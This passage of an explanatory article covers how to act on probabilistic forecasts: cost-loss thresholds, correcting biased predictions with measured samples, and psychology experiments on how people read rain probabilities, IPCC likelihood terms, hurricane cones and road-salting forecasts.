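The grower has a similar problem. The rule leaves 60 nights unprotected, and on average three of them will freeze. But if the nights are independent, there is about an 8% chance that six or more will freeze, at a cost of at least 48,000. A grower who couldn't afford that loss should protect at lower probabilities or buy insurance.

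Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calculates how much difference this makes. In the paper's example, a month has one freezing day on average, and the user's threshold is 10%. The warnings are imperfect, so catching more freezing days also means more false alarms. A user who wants the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on 8% of the mild days. A user who wants to limit the damage in an unusually bad month should accept them on 23%. According to Stephenson's formulas, accepting the higher rate raises the share of freezing days caught from 47% to 75%.

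Fear of a large loss is a reason to act sooner, so someone who takes precautions at a probability of 8% when their threshold is 12.5% may have understood the forecast correctly. This makes excessive caution hard to prove. Acting only above 50% is harder to defend, because that fear doesn't explain waiting.

### When ignoring a label is rational

A label doesn't help a user who would make the same decision whatever its value. If a frost would cost the grower's neighbour only 1,500, the neighbour's threshold for protecting the crop is 67%. The forecast never goes above 60%, so the neighbour can leave the crop unprotected all season without checking the forecast.

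At the other extreme, some American transport agencies prefer a forecast without probabilities because they will treat the roads if there is any chance of rain or snow, according to the National Research Council. This is sensible if an untreated road costs vastly more than the treatment. But at the 12.5% threshold that Richardson cites for gritting, an agency should leave the roads alone when the chance of ice is 5%.

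A label may also save too little to be worth reading. The forecast saves our grower an average of 360 a night, which easily justifies a few minutes of attention. If a frost cost 1,800, the threshold would be 56%. Over the 100 nights, never protecting would then cost 30,600 and following the rule would cost 29,400, so the forecast would save only 12 a night. Reading a label also takes mental effort, and in an emergency the extra information can delay a decision.

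The label may also be so badly calibrated that following it does harm. Suppose frost comes on 15% of the nights labelled 5%. A grower who trusts the label leaves those 60 nights unprotected and suffers nine frosts instead of three. The total cost is 112,000, more than protecting every night. ECMWF advises users in this position to go back to the long-run frequency of the event. Richardson points out that users can often correct the probabilities instead, by treating each stated 5% as 15%. Our grower would then protect every night, but a grower with a threshold of 17% could still use the forecast to skip the 60 safest nights.

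A user who ignores a label on a hunch that models are unreliable, without checking past forecasts, may happen to be right but hasn't made a well-informed decision.

### Raftery's five types of user

Few people ever calculate C/L. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, draws on five forecasting projects to describe five types of user, who need different things from a label:

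| Type | What they want from the forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|
| low stakes user | usually just the best single estimate | choosing between a sweater and a short-sleeved shirt |
| general assessor | an overall sense of how good the forecast is | a reader of the United Nations' annual HIV report |
| change assessor | whether a change is larger than expected | a health official who sees HIV rates rise |
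| risk avoider | a way to keep the chance of harm acceptably low | a commission that sets whaling quotas |
| decision theorist | probabilities to combine with known costs | a wind energy company bidding for a supply contract |

A user can respect a label while ignoring most of it, as the International Whaling Commission did when it had to limit the Inuit hunt for bowhead whales off Alaska and Siberia. Nobody knew exactly how many whales hunters could take without shrinking the population, so Raftery and other statisticians calculated a probability distribution for that number. The commission took the 5th percentile as its upper limit, set the quota slightly below it, and largely disregarded the rest of the distribution. The whale population grew substantially over the following ten years.

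The commission's scientists had considered formal decision theory but doubted that anyone could agree on how to weigh the harm of killing a whale against the benefit to an Inuit community. Choosing the 5th percentile still implied a weighting. A limit set there has a 5% chance of already being too high and a 95% chance of being too low, so the expected harm of raising it by one whale equals the expected benefit only if one whale too many is 19 times as bad as one too few.

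Even professional statisticians may not state how bad they consider each kind of error. Raftery's department had to decide how many graduate students to offer funded places without knowing how many would accept. It would lose teaching posts to other departments if too few accepted, and have to scramble for money if too many did. The head of department looked at the probabilities and made 23 offers, which left a one-in-three chance of losing posts. Raftery later worked out that this choice treated a lost post as twice as bad as an unfunded student, but nobody had said so at the time.

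Raftery's types come from experience with a few projects, so they don't show how common each type is, but they do show that the cost-loss rule is too narrow to test most users' behaviour. An observer can check a wind company's bids against its costs, but the fairer test for a whaling commission is whether it kept the risk below the level it had chosen.

### Treating predictions as data

A researcher often wants a total or an average rather than a decision about one case. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether disorder is more common among residues with a certain chemical tag. The true rates are 30% for tagged residues and 10% for untagged ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. The biologist's classifier is right 80% of the time for both disordered and folded residues.

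Of the tagged residues, 30% are disordered and 70% are folded. The classifier correctly identifies 80% of the disordered ones and misclassifies 20% of the folded ones, so it classifies 24% + 14% = 38% of the tagged residues as disordered. Of the untagged residues, 10% are disordered, and it classifies 8% + 18% = 26% as disordered. The gap between the two groups is therefore 12 percentage points in the classifier's output, down from the true 20.

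More data won't fix this. With 10,000 residues in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 10.7 to 13.3 points, so the biologist would be very confident in a wrong answer. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the classifier's mistakes.

Replacing the classifier's yes-or-no answers with calibrated probabilities can make things worse. If the tagged and untagged groups are equally large, 50% of the residues the classifier calls disordered are disordered, as are 6% of those it calls folded. These probabilities are calibrated across the whole dataset, but averaging them within each group gives 23% and 17%, a gap of only about 5 points. Using 50% for both groups ignores that a "disordered" verdict is right 63% of the time for tagged residues and 31% for untagged ones. The probabilities would need to be calibrated within each group.

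Errors can also exaggerate a difference. If the classifier wrongly reported only 5% of the folded residues in the untagged group, the observed rates would be 38% and 12.5%, a gap of 25.5 points. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, tested analyses of proteins, house prices, tree cover and incomes. Treating predictions as data sometimes biased the results by a third or more, and the bias was often not towards zero. A researcher therefore can't assume that the true effect is at least as large as the one they found.

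### Correcting the result with a small measured sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use many cheap predictions without inheriting their bias. For the tagged residues, it works like this:

1. Run the classifier on all the residues. It calls 38% of them disordered.
2. Pick some of the residues at random and find out by experiment which are disordered.
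3. Compare the classifier's answers with the experimental results for those residues. On average, the classifier's rate is 8 points too high.
4. Subtract this error from the rate for all the residues: 38% − 8% = 30%.

For the untagged residues, the error is 16 points, and 26% − 16% = 10%. The gap is back to 20 points. In practice, the measured sample gives only an estimate of the error, so the result needs a confidence interval:

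estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the predictions / N)

Here n is the number of measured cases and N is the number with only a prediction. N is usually huge, so the interval's width depends mainly on n and on how much the errors vary. If the classifier is poor, the interval is still valid but wide.

Our biologist's classifier is too poor to be much use. With 500 measured residues in each group, the interval for the tagged group is about ±3.9 points, compared with ±4.0 using the measurements alone. For the untagged group, the predictions widen the interval from ±2.6 to ±3.7. With a classifier that was right 95% of the time, the intervals would be ±2.0 and ±1.9. Kluger and colleagues use a version that gives poor predictions less weight, so that with large samples the interval is no wider than it would be without the predictions.

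Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on a real question of this kind, whether cells attach chemical tags, such as phosphate groups, more often to disordered regions. *The structural context of posttranslational modifications at a proteome-wide scale* (Bludau, Willems and colleagues, 2022) had used AlphaFold's predictions to study this question. Angelopoulos and colleagues took 10,803 data points from that work for which they also had the true disorder labels. In each of 100 trials, they kept the true labels for a random sample and hid the rest.

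They measured the link between tags and disorder with an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so in the invented example the odds ratio is (0.30/0.70) / (0.10/0.90), or about 3.9. A ratio of 1 would mean no link. To get an interval for the ratio, they corrected the disorder rate in each group as above, then combined the highest plausible rate in one group with the lowest in the other, and vice versa.

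Treating AlphaFold's predictions as measured data substantially overestimated the odds ratio and gave an interval that was far too narrow. The corrected intervals were reliable and always narrower than those from the measurements alone. Showing that the odds ratio was above 1 took 316 measured cases with the predictions and 799 without them.

The measured sample has to be random, or the researcher has to know each case's chance of selection. Kluger and colleagues used the same AlphaFold data to study two tags at once. They measured about 250 cases for each combination of tags, including rare combinations, then gave more weight to cases that had been less likely to be chosen. A biologist who uses the structures already in the archives can't do this. Bludau and colleagues note that experimental structures favour the stable parts of proteins. AlphaFold's errors are smallest there, so the correction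 would be too small.

### The bias from dropping doubtful cases

A common way to respect confidence scores is to discard every case below some cut-off, which makes the remaining predictions more accurate. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026), dropping the 40% of an AI model's answers with the lowest confidence scores raised its accuracy on one set of biology questions from 85.2% to 97.1%.

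The same cut-off may not work for other sets of questions. When that model was at least 90% confident, it was wrong on 3.9% of the biology questions but on 38.1% of questions about research papers, though the second figure is based on only 21 answers.

Filtering works well for choosing individual cases, such as a protein to use in a drug project. It can distort an average, because the remaining cases are the easy ones. *ClarAVy* (2025), which describes a tool for sorting malicious software into families, warns researchers about this. Files the tool labels with high confidence are probably worse at evading detection, so a collection of only those files would make malware look easier to catch than it is.

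With proteins, the filter can remove the very thing under study. AlphaFold 2 predicts about two thirds of the human proteome accurately, and the rest consists largely of disordered regions, according to Laurents (2022), in *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. Suppose our biologist drops every residue with a pLDDT below 70. Assume that this keeps 90% of the folded residues and, in line with AlphaFold 2's record on human proteins, 14% of the disordered ones:

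| | Tagged | Untagged |
|---|---|---|
| Residues before filtering | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Disordered before filtering | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) |
| Disordered residues kept | 42 | 14 |
| Folded residues kept | 630 | 810 |
| Disordered after filtering | 6.3% | 1.7% |

The gap falls from 20 points to less than 5, even if the biologist classifies every remaining residue correctly. The odds ratio stays at 3.9 only because the filter affects both groups equally. If the filter kept 28% of the disordered residues in the tagged group, perhaps because many of them take on a fixed shape when they bind a partner, the odds ratio would double to 7.7.

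Bludau and colleagues used the uncertainty in their calculation instead of filtering by it. To judge whether a residue was disordered, they counted how many others lay nearby, since folded regions are more tightly packed. They counted a neighbour only if its distance plus the PAE was still within their cutoff. This raised the share of disordered residues they detected from 79% to 86%, at the same false positive rate.

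Researchers can also use low confidence to decide where to measure. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) had language models rate texts for politeness, stance and bias, and used the models' confidence to choose which texts people should rate as well. They then used the human ratings to correct the overall results. This method needed over 25% fewer human ratings in each task, without discarding the uncertain cases.

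## Experiments on how people read probabilities, likelihood words and forecast maps

The fruit grower in the cost-loss example knew what a 20% chance of frost meant. Psychologists have tested whether real readers understand such labels. Most people understand the percentage itself but are worse at working out what it is a percentage of. Many interpret likelihood words as less extreme than their official definitions, and some don't realise that forecast maps are showing them uncertainty.

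### What a 30% chance of rain refers to

By the late 1970s, some American meteorologists wanted to drop rain probabilities from public forecasts because surveys suggested that people misunderstood them. In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) pointed out that a person can misunderstand either the event being forecast or its probability, and that the surveys had tested only understanding of the event. They gave a questionnaire covering both to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, mostly students who had answered an advertisement in a campus newspaper.

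Only 39% of respondents knew that the forecast was for rain at a particular point in the area, while 56% thought it was for rain somewhere in the area. They understood the probabilities much better. On one question 90% chose the right meaning, and on a harder one 65% did. Another 21% got the harder question wrong only because their answer said rain would fall on "exactly" two of ten such occasions.

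Murphy and colleagues also asked about a forecast without a number, "precipitation is likely today". Only 28% identified the event correctly, so removing the percentages would not have ended the confusion. The sample was small and far from representative, but 43% of 236 people in trial runs in four other American cities also took a rain probability as a forecast for the whole area.

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, put a similar question to 750 people in public places in five cities. They offered three meanings for the forecast: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. The third is correct. About two thirds of New Yorkers chose it, compared with a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. In all four European cities, people most often chose 30% of the time, and most often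 picked the correct answer as the least appropriate of the three.

Familiarity with rain probabilities doesn't explain much of this. New York's media had reported them since 1965 and Amsterdam's since 1975, while Athens's didn't report them, yet Amsterdam's results were no closer to New York's than those of the other European cities. The share of a person's life spent in a country with such forecasts correlated at only 0.2 with choosing the right answer. Forecasters may have added to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website explained a 10–30% chance of rain as both "almost none" and "almost nowhere", which mixes up the chance of rain with the area it covers.

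Some people misread a 30% chance of rain as meaning that it will rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the region, so they think rain is certain. In *Probability of Precipitation*, Joslyn, Nadav-Greenberg and Nichols (2009) looked for ways to prevent this mistake in three experiments with more than 450 students in the rainy Pacific Northwest. They asked the students how much of the time it would rain and over how much of the area. The right answer to both questions was "can't tell from this forecast". In the first experiment, 43% got both right, according to the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009). In the third, 52% did, and students made fewer errors if the forecast also gave the chance of no rain.

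Part of the problem may lie in the wording of the tests. In *Not as gloomy as we thought*, Juanchich and Sirota (2018) asked 92 Americans to rate the sentence "It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow", and about a third called it absolutely incomprehensible. They replaced it with a version in which rain falls "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". Of the people who picked one of the listed meanings, 67% chose the new version, compared with 53% who had chosen the old one in their earlier study of workers from the same website.

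In a pilot study, 29% of 121 people misread the new wording as referring to a share of forecasters rather than of computer simulations. The test didn't list that reading as a separate answer, so some of those who chose the "right" answer may have believed that 30% of meteorologists expected rain. A plainer question in the same study, which asked what the forecast left uncertain, is better evidence. In response, 73% recognised that it might not rain at all, while about a quarter were sure it would rain and unsure only where or for how long. The participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general.

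Results also vary between questions, even when the same people answer them. Juanchich and Sirota cite an American survey in which 29% gave the right answer to one question about a rain forecast and 19% to another, but only 7% got both right. So none of these figures precisely measures how many people understand the forecast. The Eugene finding that people have more trouble understanding the event than the percentage is more dependable. Forecasters can address this by naming the place and the period.

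### How people translate "very likely"

The IPCC defines its likelihood words with a table of probabilities. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers give the words the same meaning. They showed 223 people at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability its authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, and a second could open the IPCC's table by clicking a button. A third group saw the official range of probabilities beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

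| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader came close to the intended meanings of the two positive terms but didn't distinguish "very unlikely" from "unlikely". Individuals differed widely, and a quarter put "very likely" below 70%. To get enough negative terms, Budescu and colleagues had reversed some of the sentences, which produced confusing double negatives, such as that it is very unlikely that heat waves will *not* become more frequent. But only one of the three "very unlikely" sentences had this problem, and estimates didn't differ systematically between sentences that used the same term.

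The table behind the button helped only a little. Participants also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors could have meant. For the four terms above, this whole range fell within the official one in 6% of cases without the table and 14% with it. Printing numerical ranges in the sentence helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Participants who saw narrower printed ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, so they were evidently using the numbers.

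The same approach worked outside Illinois. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. Almost 11,000 people read eight IPCC sentences, some with the official table supplied separately and some with the numbers in each sentence. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives the share of estimates that agreed with the official ranges. The last column below shows the share expected from picking numbers between 0 and 100 at random.

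| Term | Table supplied separately | Numbers in the sentence | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| very unlikely | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| unlikely | 37% | 43% | 33% |
| likely | 38% | 48% | 34% |
| very likely | 19% | 37% | 10% |

Readers with the separate table barely beat random numbers on "likely" and "unlikely". This measure is harsh, since it counts an answer of 88% for "very likely" as just as wrong as 20%. But in every sample, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and most people put "very likely" at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. A few confused answers would lower the average for "very likely" anyway, because nobody can answer above 100% to offset them, but that can't explain why most people answered around 70%.

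Adding the numbers roughly doubled agreement with the official ranges for the two extreme terms. But 63% of estimates for "very likely" still fell outside the official range, even though the sentence included the words "greater than 90%". Some participants may have skipped the numbers, and others may have given their own view of the climate claim instead of the authors'. The experiment can't distinguish readers who misunderstand the label from those who don't believe it.

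Budescu wants the IPCC to print numbers beside the words every time, and to change the definitions to match ordinary usage. He and other researchers derived new cut-offs from Americans' answers, then tested them on the British and Australian samples. About 40% of estimates agreed with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the official ones. Some of this improvement comes from giving the extreme terms wider ranges, which estimates are more likely to fall within. Widening "very likely" would also make it less informative and give it a different meaning from the one in older reports, while printing the numbers has neither drawback.

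### The hurricane cone

When a hurricane approaches the United States, the best-known forecast map shows a white cone spreading out from the storm's present position. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season*, forecasters mark where they expect the storm's centre to be at set times over the next five days. Around each point they place an imaginary circle large enough to contain two thirds of the agency's forecast errors from the previous five years, and the cone is the area the circles sweep out. In the Atlantic in 2026, the circle has a radius of 39 nautical miles (72 km) one day ahead and 200 nautical miles (370 km) five days ahead.

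The cone therefore widens only because forecasts are less accurate further ahead. It does not show the size of the storm, and the storm's centre will be outside any given circle about one time in three.

Ruginski and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Cone of Uncertainty*, tested how non-experts read hurricane forecast maps. Each participant saw one of five displays: three versions of the cone, an ensemble of possible tracks, or a single track with no uncertainty. None of the displays was meant to convey damage, but Joslyn and Savelli (2021) report in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* that people who saw uncertainty displays inferred that the hurricane would do more damage as time went on, while those who saw the single track did not.

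In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) asked about storm size and intensity separately, because more damage could mean a larger storm or a stronger one. Participants thought that both increased more over time when they saw the cone than when they saw an ensemble of tracks, and their own descriptions of the cone were consistent with this. Padilla and colleagues attribute the difference to the cone's prominent border, which looks like the outline of a growing object and which an ensemble lacks.

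Maps that show an ensemble of tracks lead to a different mistake. In these experiments, participants judged the damage to oil rigs at marked places on the map. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Preparing for Nate and Ophelia*, they paid too much attention to whether a line ran through a particular spot. The lines are only a sample of the tracks the storm might take, so a rig directly under one is in hardly more danger than a rig just beside it. The danger depends on how close together the lines are in that part of the sea.

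The cone's border can also lead viewers to think the danger ends there. A hurricane's wind, rain and storm surge can reach well beyond the cone, even when the storm's centre stays inside it. This mistake becomes more dangerous as forecasts improve, because the cone narrows but hurricanes do not shrink, so more of the towns at risk fall outside it. The Atlantic cone for 2026 is about 4 to 8% narrower than the 2025 one at most forecast times.

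Attempts to redesign the cone have had limited success. In *Beautiful Visualizations Slain by Ugly Facts*, Millet, Cairo and colleagues (2020) studied common misconceptions about the cone, then drew two new versions that they expected non-experts to understand more easily. The results were mixed.

The National Hurricane Center changed the map again around 15 May 2026, adding watches and warnings for inland areas to its standard cone. Earlier versions showed them only for the coast. People who live inland can now see whether a warning covers their home without guessing from the edge of the cone. The center tried this version during the 2024 and 2025 seasons, and cites strong support from users and advice from social scientists.

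A second change was still experimental during the 2026 season, with comments open until 30 November. The center replaced the circles with ellipses, which treat errors in the storm's speed and direction separately, and based them on the 90th percentile of past errors instead of the 67th. It expects the storm's centre to stay within each ellipse 90% of the time. If the new cone performs as intended, its edge will be less misleading. But the cone still widens with time, so people may still think it shows the storm growing.

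User comments are a poor test of either change. Joslyn and Savelli cite a study in which people said which climate graphic they found easiest to understand and then answered questions about what the graphics showed. Their choices were largely unrelated to how well they answered. People tend to prefer what they already know, so their comments would favour the familiar cone over a clearer replacement.

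### Deterministic reading

Misreading the cone is one example of a wider error that Joslyn and Savelli call deterministic construal, in which a viewer mistakes a picture of uncertainty for a picture of a definite quantity, such as the size of a storm. The clearest evidence of this error comes from a much simpler forecast.

Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users*, ran three experiments with interval forecasts for daytime highs and night-time lows, such as a forecast high of 53°F with an 80% chance that it will be between 49 and 56. Some participants read the interval as text, and others also saw it as a bracket with the two temperatures at its ends. Some of those who saw the bracket thought it showed how the temperature would change over the day, so in this example they would expect 56 in the afternoon and 49 at night. Almost nobody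 made this mistake with the text alone, and the bracket had no offsetting advantages.

These people failed to see that the bracket showed uncertainty, but they probably knew that forecasts can be wrong. In other work by Joslyn and Savelli, people who saw only a single forecast temperature still expected it to be somewhat wrong, and more so for days further ahead. Weather graphics usually show highs and lows, so a viewer in a hurry could easily take two temperatures joined by a line for a high and a low.

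Joslyn suggests a more general cause, which also fits the rain forecasts. Keeping several possible outcomes in mind, along with their chances and consequences, takes effort. It is easier to settle on one outcome and treat it as certain, and people may not notice they have done so. Someone who reads "30% chance of rain" as "rain for 30% of the time" has only one outcome to keep in mind instead of two.

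Many experiments can't detect this error because their instructions tell participants that the graphic shows uncertainty. Visitors to a weather website aren't told this, so the error could be more common there than in the laboratory. It can be simple to fix. When Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) left out the graphic in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* and gave the interval only in words and numbers, the deterministic readings disappeared.

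### What the reviews conclude

Ripberger and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, identified 327 studies and drew two main conclusions. They say the research "strongly suggests" that average people can understand and use probabilities if forecasters present them with care, and that when they do, probabilities generally improve decisions.

They are less sure of some of the details. The table below follows Mylne's summary for the Met Office, *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (2023), and includes his count of the references supporting each finding.

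| Finding | Strength of the evidence | References |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities lead to better decisions, more trust or better understanding than single forecasts | strong; nearly all studies agree | 15 |
| A number should stand beside every likelihood word | strong | 7 |
| Forecasters should avoid vague phrases such as "it is possible" | strong | 3 |
| Maps that include probabilities improve understanding of the risk | studies generally agree | 7 |
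| Ensemble displays draw attention to unlikely outcomes, but may distract from the likeliest | studies generally agree | 3 |
| Percentages work better than frequencies such as "3 in 10", or the reverse | equivocal | many on each side |

"Strong" here seems to mean that the studies agree in their results, since in one case there are only three. Ripberger and colleagues also warn that map studies are hard to combine, because a hurricane track and a thunderstorm warning raise different problems.

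The condition about careful presentation makes the general conclusion hard to disprove, because one can blame almost any failure on the display. The conclusion therefore gives little help to someone designing a new label. Mylne goes further and concludes that uncertainty information doesn't cause confusion or misinterpretation compared with single forecasts. This is too strong for pictures, because the uncertainty display can itself cause misreadings. People can mistake a bracket for the day's temperature range only when the forecast includes a bracket, and the single hurricane track did not make people expect growing damage.

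The review also lists ways that context changes how people read a label. A person who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1 to 5% may take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10 to 15%. People may judge a forecast of a 70% chance of sun to be more accurate than one of a 30% chance of rain, even if the two are equivalent. A moderate risk worries people more if the risk was low the day before than if it was high. Putting a number beside the words should help with the first problem, but not with the other two.

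### Whether misunderstanding changes behaviour

Misunderstanding a forecast doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked participants how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an errand of about an hour. Those who had chosen the correct meaning of the forecast gave an average of 56%, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage meant the share of the time it would rain and 51% for those who thought it meant the share of the region where it would rain.

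The differences are small, perhaps because the mistake hardly affects whether to carry an umbrella. Someone who thinks a 30% chance of rain means rain for 30% of the day would still expect roughly a 30% chance of being rained on during a few minutes outside. Someone who thinks it means rain over 30% of the city would expect about the same chance on a randomly chosen street.

Juanchich and Sirota describe a farmer who needs a whole dry day to harvest, takes a 20% chance of rain to mean certain rain for part of the day, puts off the harvest and loses some of the crop. Under the cost-loss rule, this farmer would take precautions at any threshold, because they treat a 20% probability as 100%. Joslyn and colleagues found a milder effect among their students. Those who misread the forecast were more likely to say they would take an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket.

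The umbrella and jacket decisions were both hypothetical, with no consequences for the people making them. Grounds and colleagues compared people's understanding with the quality of their decisions. Some participants gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%, and many overestimated the probabilities they were asked about. But overestimating was not consistently related to decision quality, so judging participants by comprehension alone could have missed some who used the forecast well.

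## Experiments on weather decisions with and without uncertainty information

Researchers test whether uncertainty labels improve decisions by showing the labels to some people but not others and comparing their choices. Most of these experiments use a game about icy roads. Players who see uncertainty information usually make better decisions, but they still fall well short of the best possible play.

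### The road-salting game

For *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* (2006), Roulston, Bolton and colleagues recruited 51 students at Pennsylvania State University, very few of them meteorologists. Each student managed an imaginary company that kept a city's roads free of ice. The city paid 30,000 tokens a month, and salting the roads cost 1,000 tokens a night. If a student didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, the city charged a penalty of between 2,000 tokens (on Saturdays) and 10,000 (on Wednesdays). Under the cost-loss rule, students should have salted when the chance of freezing was above 10% on Wednesdays and above 50% on Saturdays.

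All the students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Seventeen saw only this, though they knew it would be wrong by about 2°F on average. Another 19 also saw that night's standard error, which gave a range with a two-thirds chance of containing the real temperature. The other 15 saw the forecast, the standard error and the chance of freezing. Everyone played three games of 30 nights. The experimenters then chose one game at random and paid a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left at the end of it.

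Roulston and colleagues scored each decision by its expected profit, the average result if the student could repeat it many times, so that luck with the weather didn't count. Students who saw only the temperature averaged 14,180 tokens a game. Those who also saw the standard error averaged 15,590, and those who saw the chance of freezing as well averaged 15,840, improvements of 10% and 12%. Both groups with uncertainty information also took less risk. Adding the chance of freezing made no significant difference. The paper plots the best possible score on a graph but doesn't state its value.

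The students' actual profits were almost the same in all three groups because the weather happened to favour those who gambled. A student who judged the uncertainty information by those profits would have thought it worthless.

The advantage also shrank over time, from more than 2,000 tokens in the first game to about 1,200 in the third, where it was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. One reason is that the information mattered on fewer nights. A player who salted whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing would have made the wrong choice on six nights in the first game, but only two in the second and three in the third. The students may also have learned from experience. Everyone played the games in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

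### Probabilities compared with advice

To help people make good decisions, a forecaster could give them a probability or just tell them what to do. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) compared the two approaches in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. LeClerc (2014) describes the experiments in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

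The first experiment involved 304 psychology students at the University of Washington, who received course credit and could win a little money. Salting cost $1,000 a night in game money, and the penalty for not salting before a freeze was always $6,000, so salting was the better choice when the chance of freezing was above 17%. Over 120 nights, one group saw only the forecast temperature. A second also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a number of "days like this" out of 100. The fourth saw a computer's recommendation to salt or not, based on the cost-loss rule. On half the nights, the experimenters doubled the typical forecast error.

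The table shows how much more the students' decisions cost per night, on average, than the best possible ones:

| Forecast | More accurate forecasts | Less accurate forecasts | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| with advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| with percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| with days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Probabilities in either form removed about a third of the excess cost and raised trust, though only to the middle of the scale. The advice would have produced perfect play if students had followed it, but they gave up on it after three nights on average, and it made no significant difference to costs.

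Students could use the probabilities without knowing the theory. Of the 155 who saw them, only two described a strategy that resembled comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. According to Grantome's summary of the wider research project, participants became better at telling when to take precautions, although their choices weren't optimal and they might not have been able to explain probability.

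The remaining gap is larger than it looks. A student who ignored the forecasts and salted every night would have spent $1,000 a night. With the more accurate forecasts, that is only $76 more than the best possible strategy, and the student would have done slightly better than the average student with probabilities. With the less accurate forecasts, salting every night was the best possible strategy because the chance of freezing was never below 26%.

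The benefit also depended on the order of the forecasts. The figures in the table come from the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among the 134 who saw the less accurate forecasts first, probabilities made no significant difference to decisions or trust, even after the forecasts improved. LeClerc suggests that these students lost trust early and did not regain it. If so, probabilities help preserve trust in a decent forecast but do little to restore it after a source has started badly.

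### Too little action just above the threshold

All groups salted on some nights when they shouldn't have and left the roads alone on some nights when they should have salted. The second mistake was much more common near the threshold. This table gives the share of nights on which students salted:

| Forecast | 10–16% chance of freezing (best not to salt) | 17–23% chance (best to salt) |
|---|---|---|
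| temperature only | 30% | 49% |
| with advice | 22% | 49% |
| with percentage | 10% | 35% |
| with days out of 100 | 21% | 46% |

In this range, seeing a percentage mainly made students salt less, which was correct only when the percentage was below the threshold. Students who mentioned a cut-off put it at about 31% on average, or 27 days out of 100, but the correct cut-off was 17%. Students salted too often at the lowest probabilities and too seldom at higher ones, but their main error was requiring too high a probability before they salted.

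Mistakes cost less when the chance of freezing is close to the threshold. Leaving the roads unsalted at a 20% chance of freezing costs an average of $200 more than salting them, while doing so at 40% costs $1,400 more. Probabilities helped students most with the more expensive mistakes. LeClerc compared decisions on nights when salting was the right choice at both levels of forecast accuracy. When the forecasts became less accurate, students with probabilities salted more often (72% of nights, up from 64%), as they should have, because the chance of freezing had risen, while students without probabilities salted less often (58%, down from 63%).

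LeClerc attributes the general reluctance to salt partly to people's tendency to risk a larger loss rather than accept a certain one, in this case the cost of salting. The payment rule may also have contributed. Students received a dollar for every $1,000 of game money above $24,000, the amount that someone who salted every night would have had left. They therefore had to skip salting on some nights to earn anything, and they lost nothing by finishing further below $24,000. All the groups had the same rule, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it makes the experiment a poor guide to how cautious people are with their own money.

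Two follow-up experiments tested ways to make the advice more useful. Explaining it to students, with either the arithmetic or its long-run benefits, did not lower their average costs or increase their trust, though advice of any kind reduced mistakes near the threshold. Combining advice with probabilities did reduce the average cost, from $1,121 a night to between $1,034 and $1,054. But even with both, students failed to salt on more than half of the nights just above the threshold.

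Changing how a forecast expresses risk can make people more cautious, but this isn't always an improvement. According to Grantome's summary, people take more precautions against rare disasters when a forecast compares the risk with its usual level, as in "6 times more likely tonight than on a typical winter night". If the usual chance is 0.5%, six times that is only 3%, far below the threshold in the salting game.

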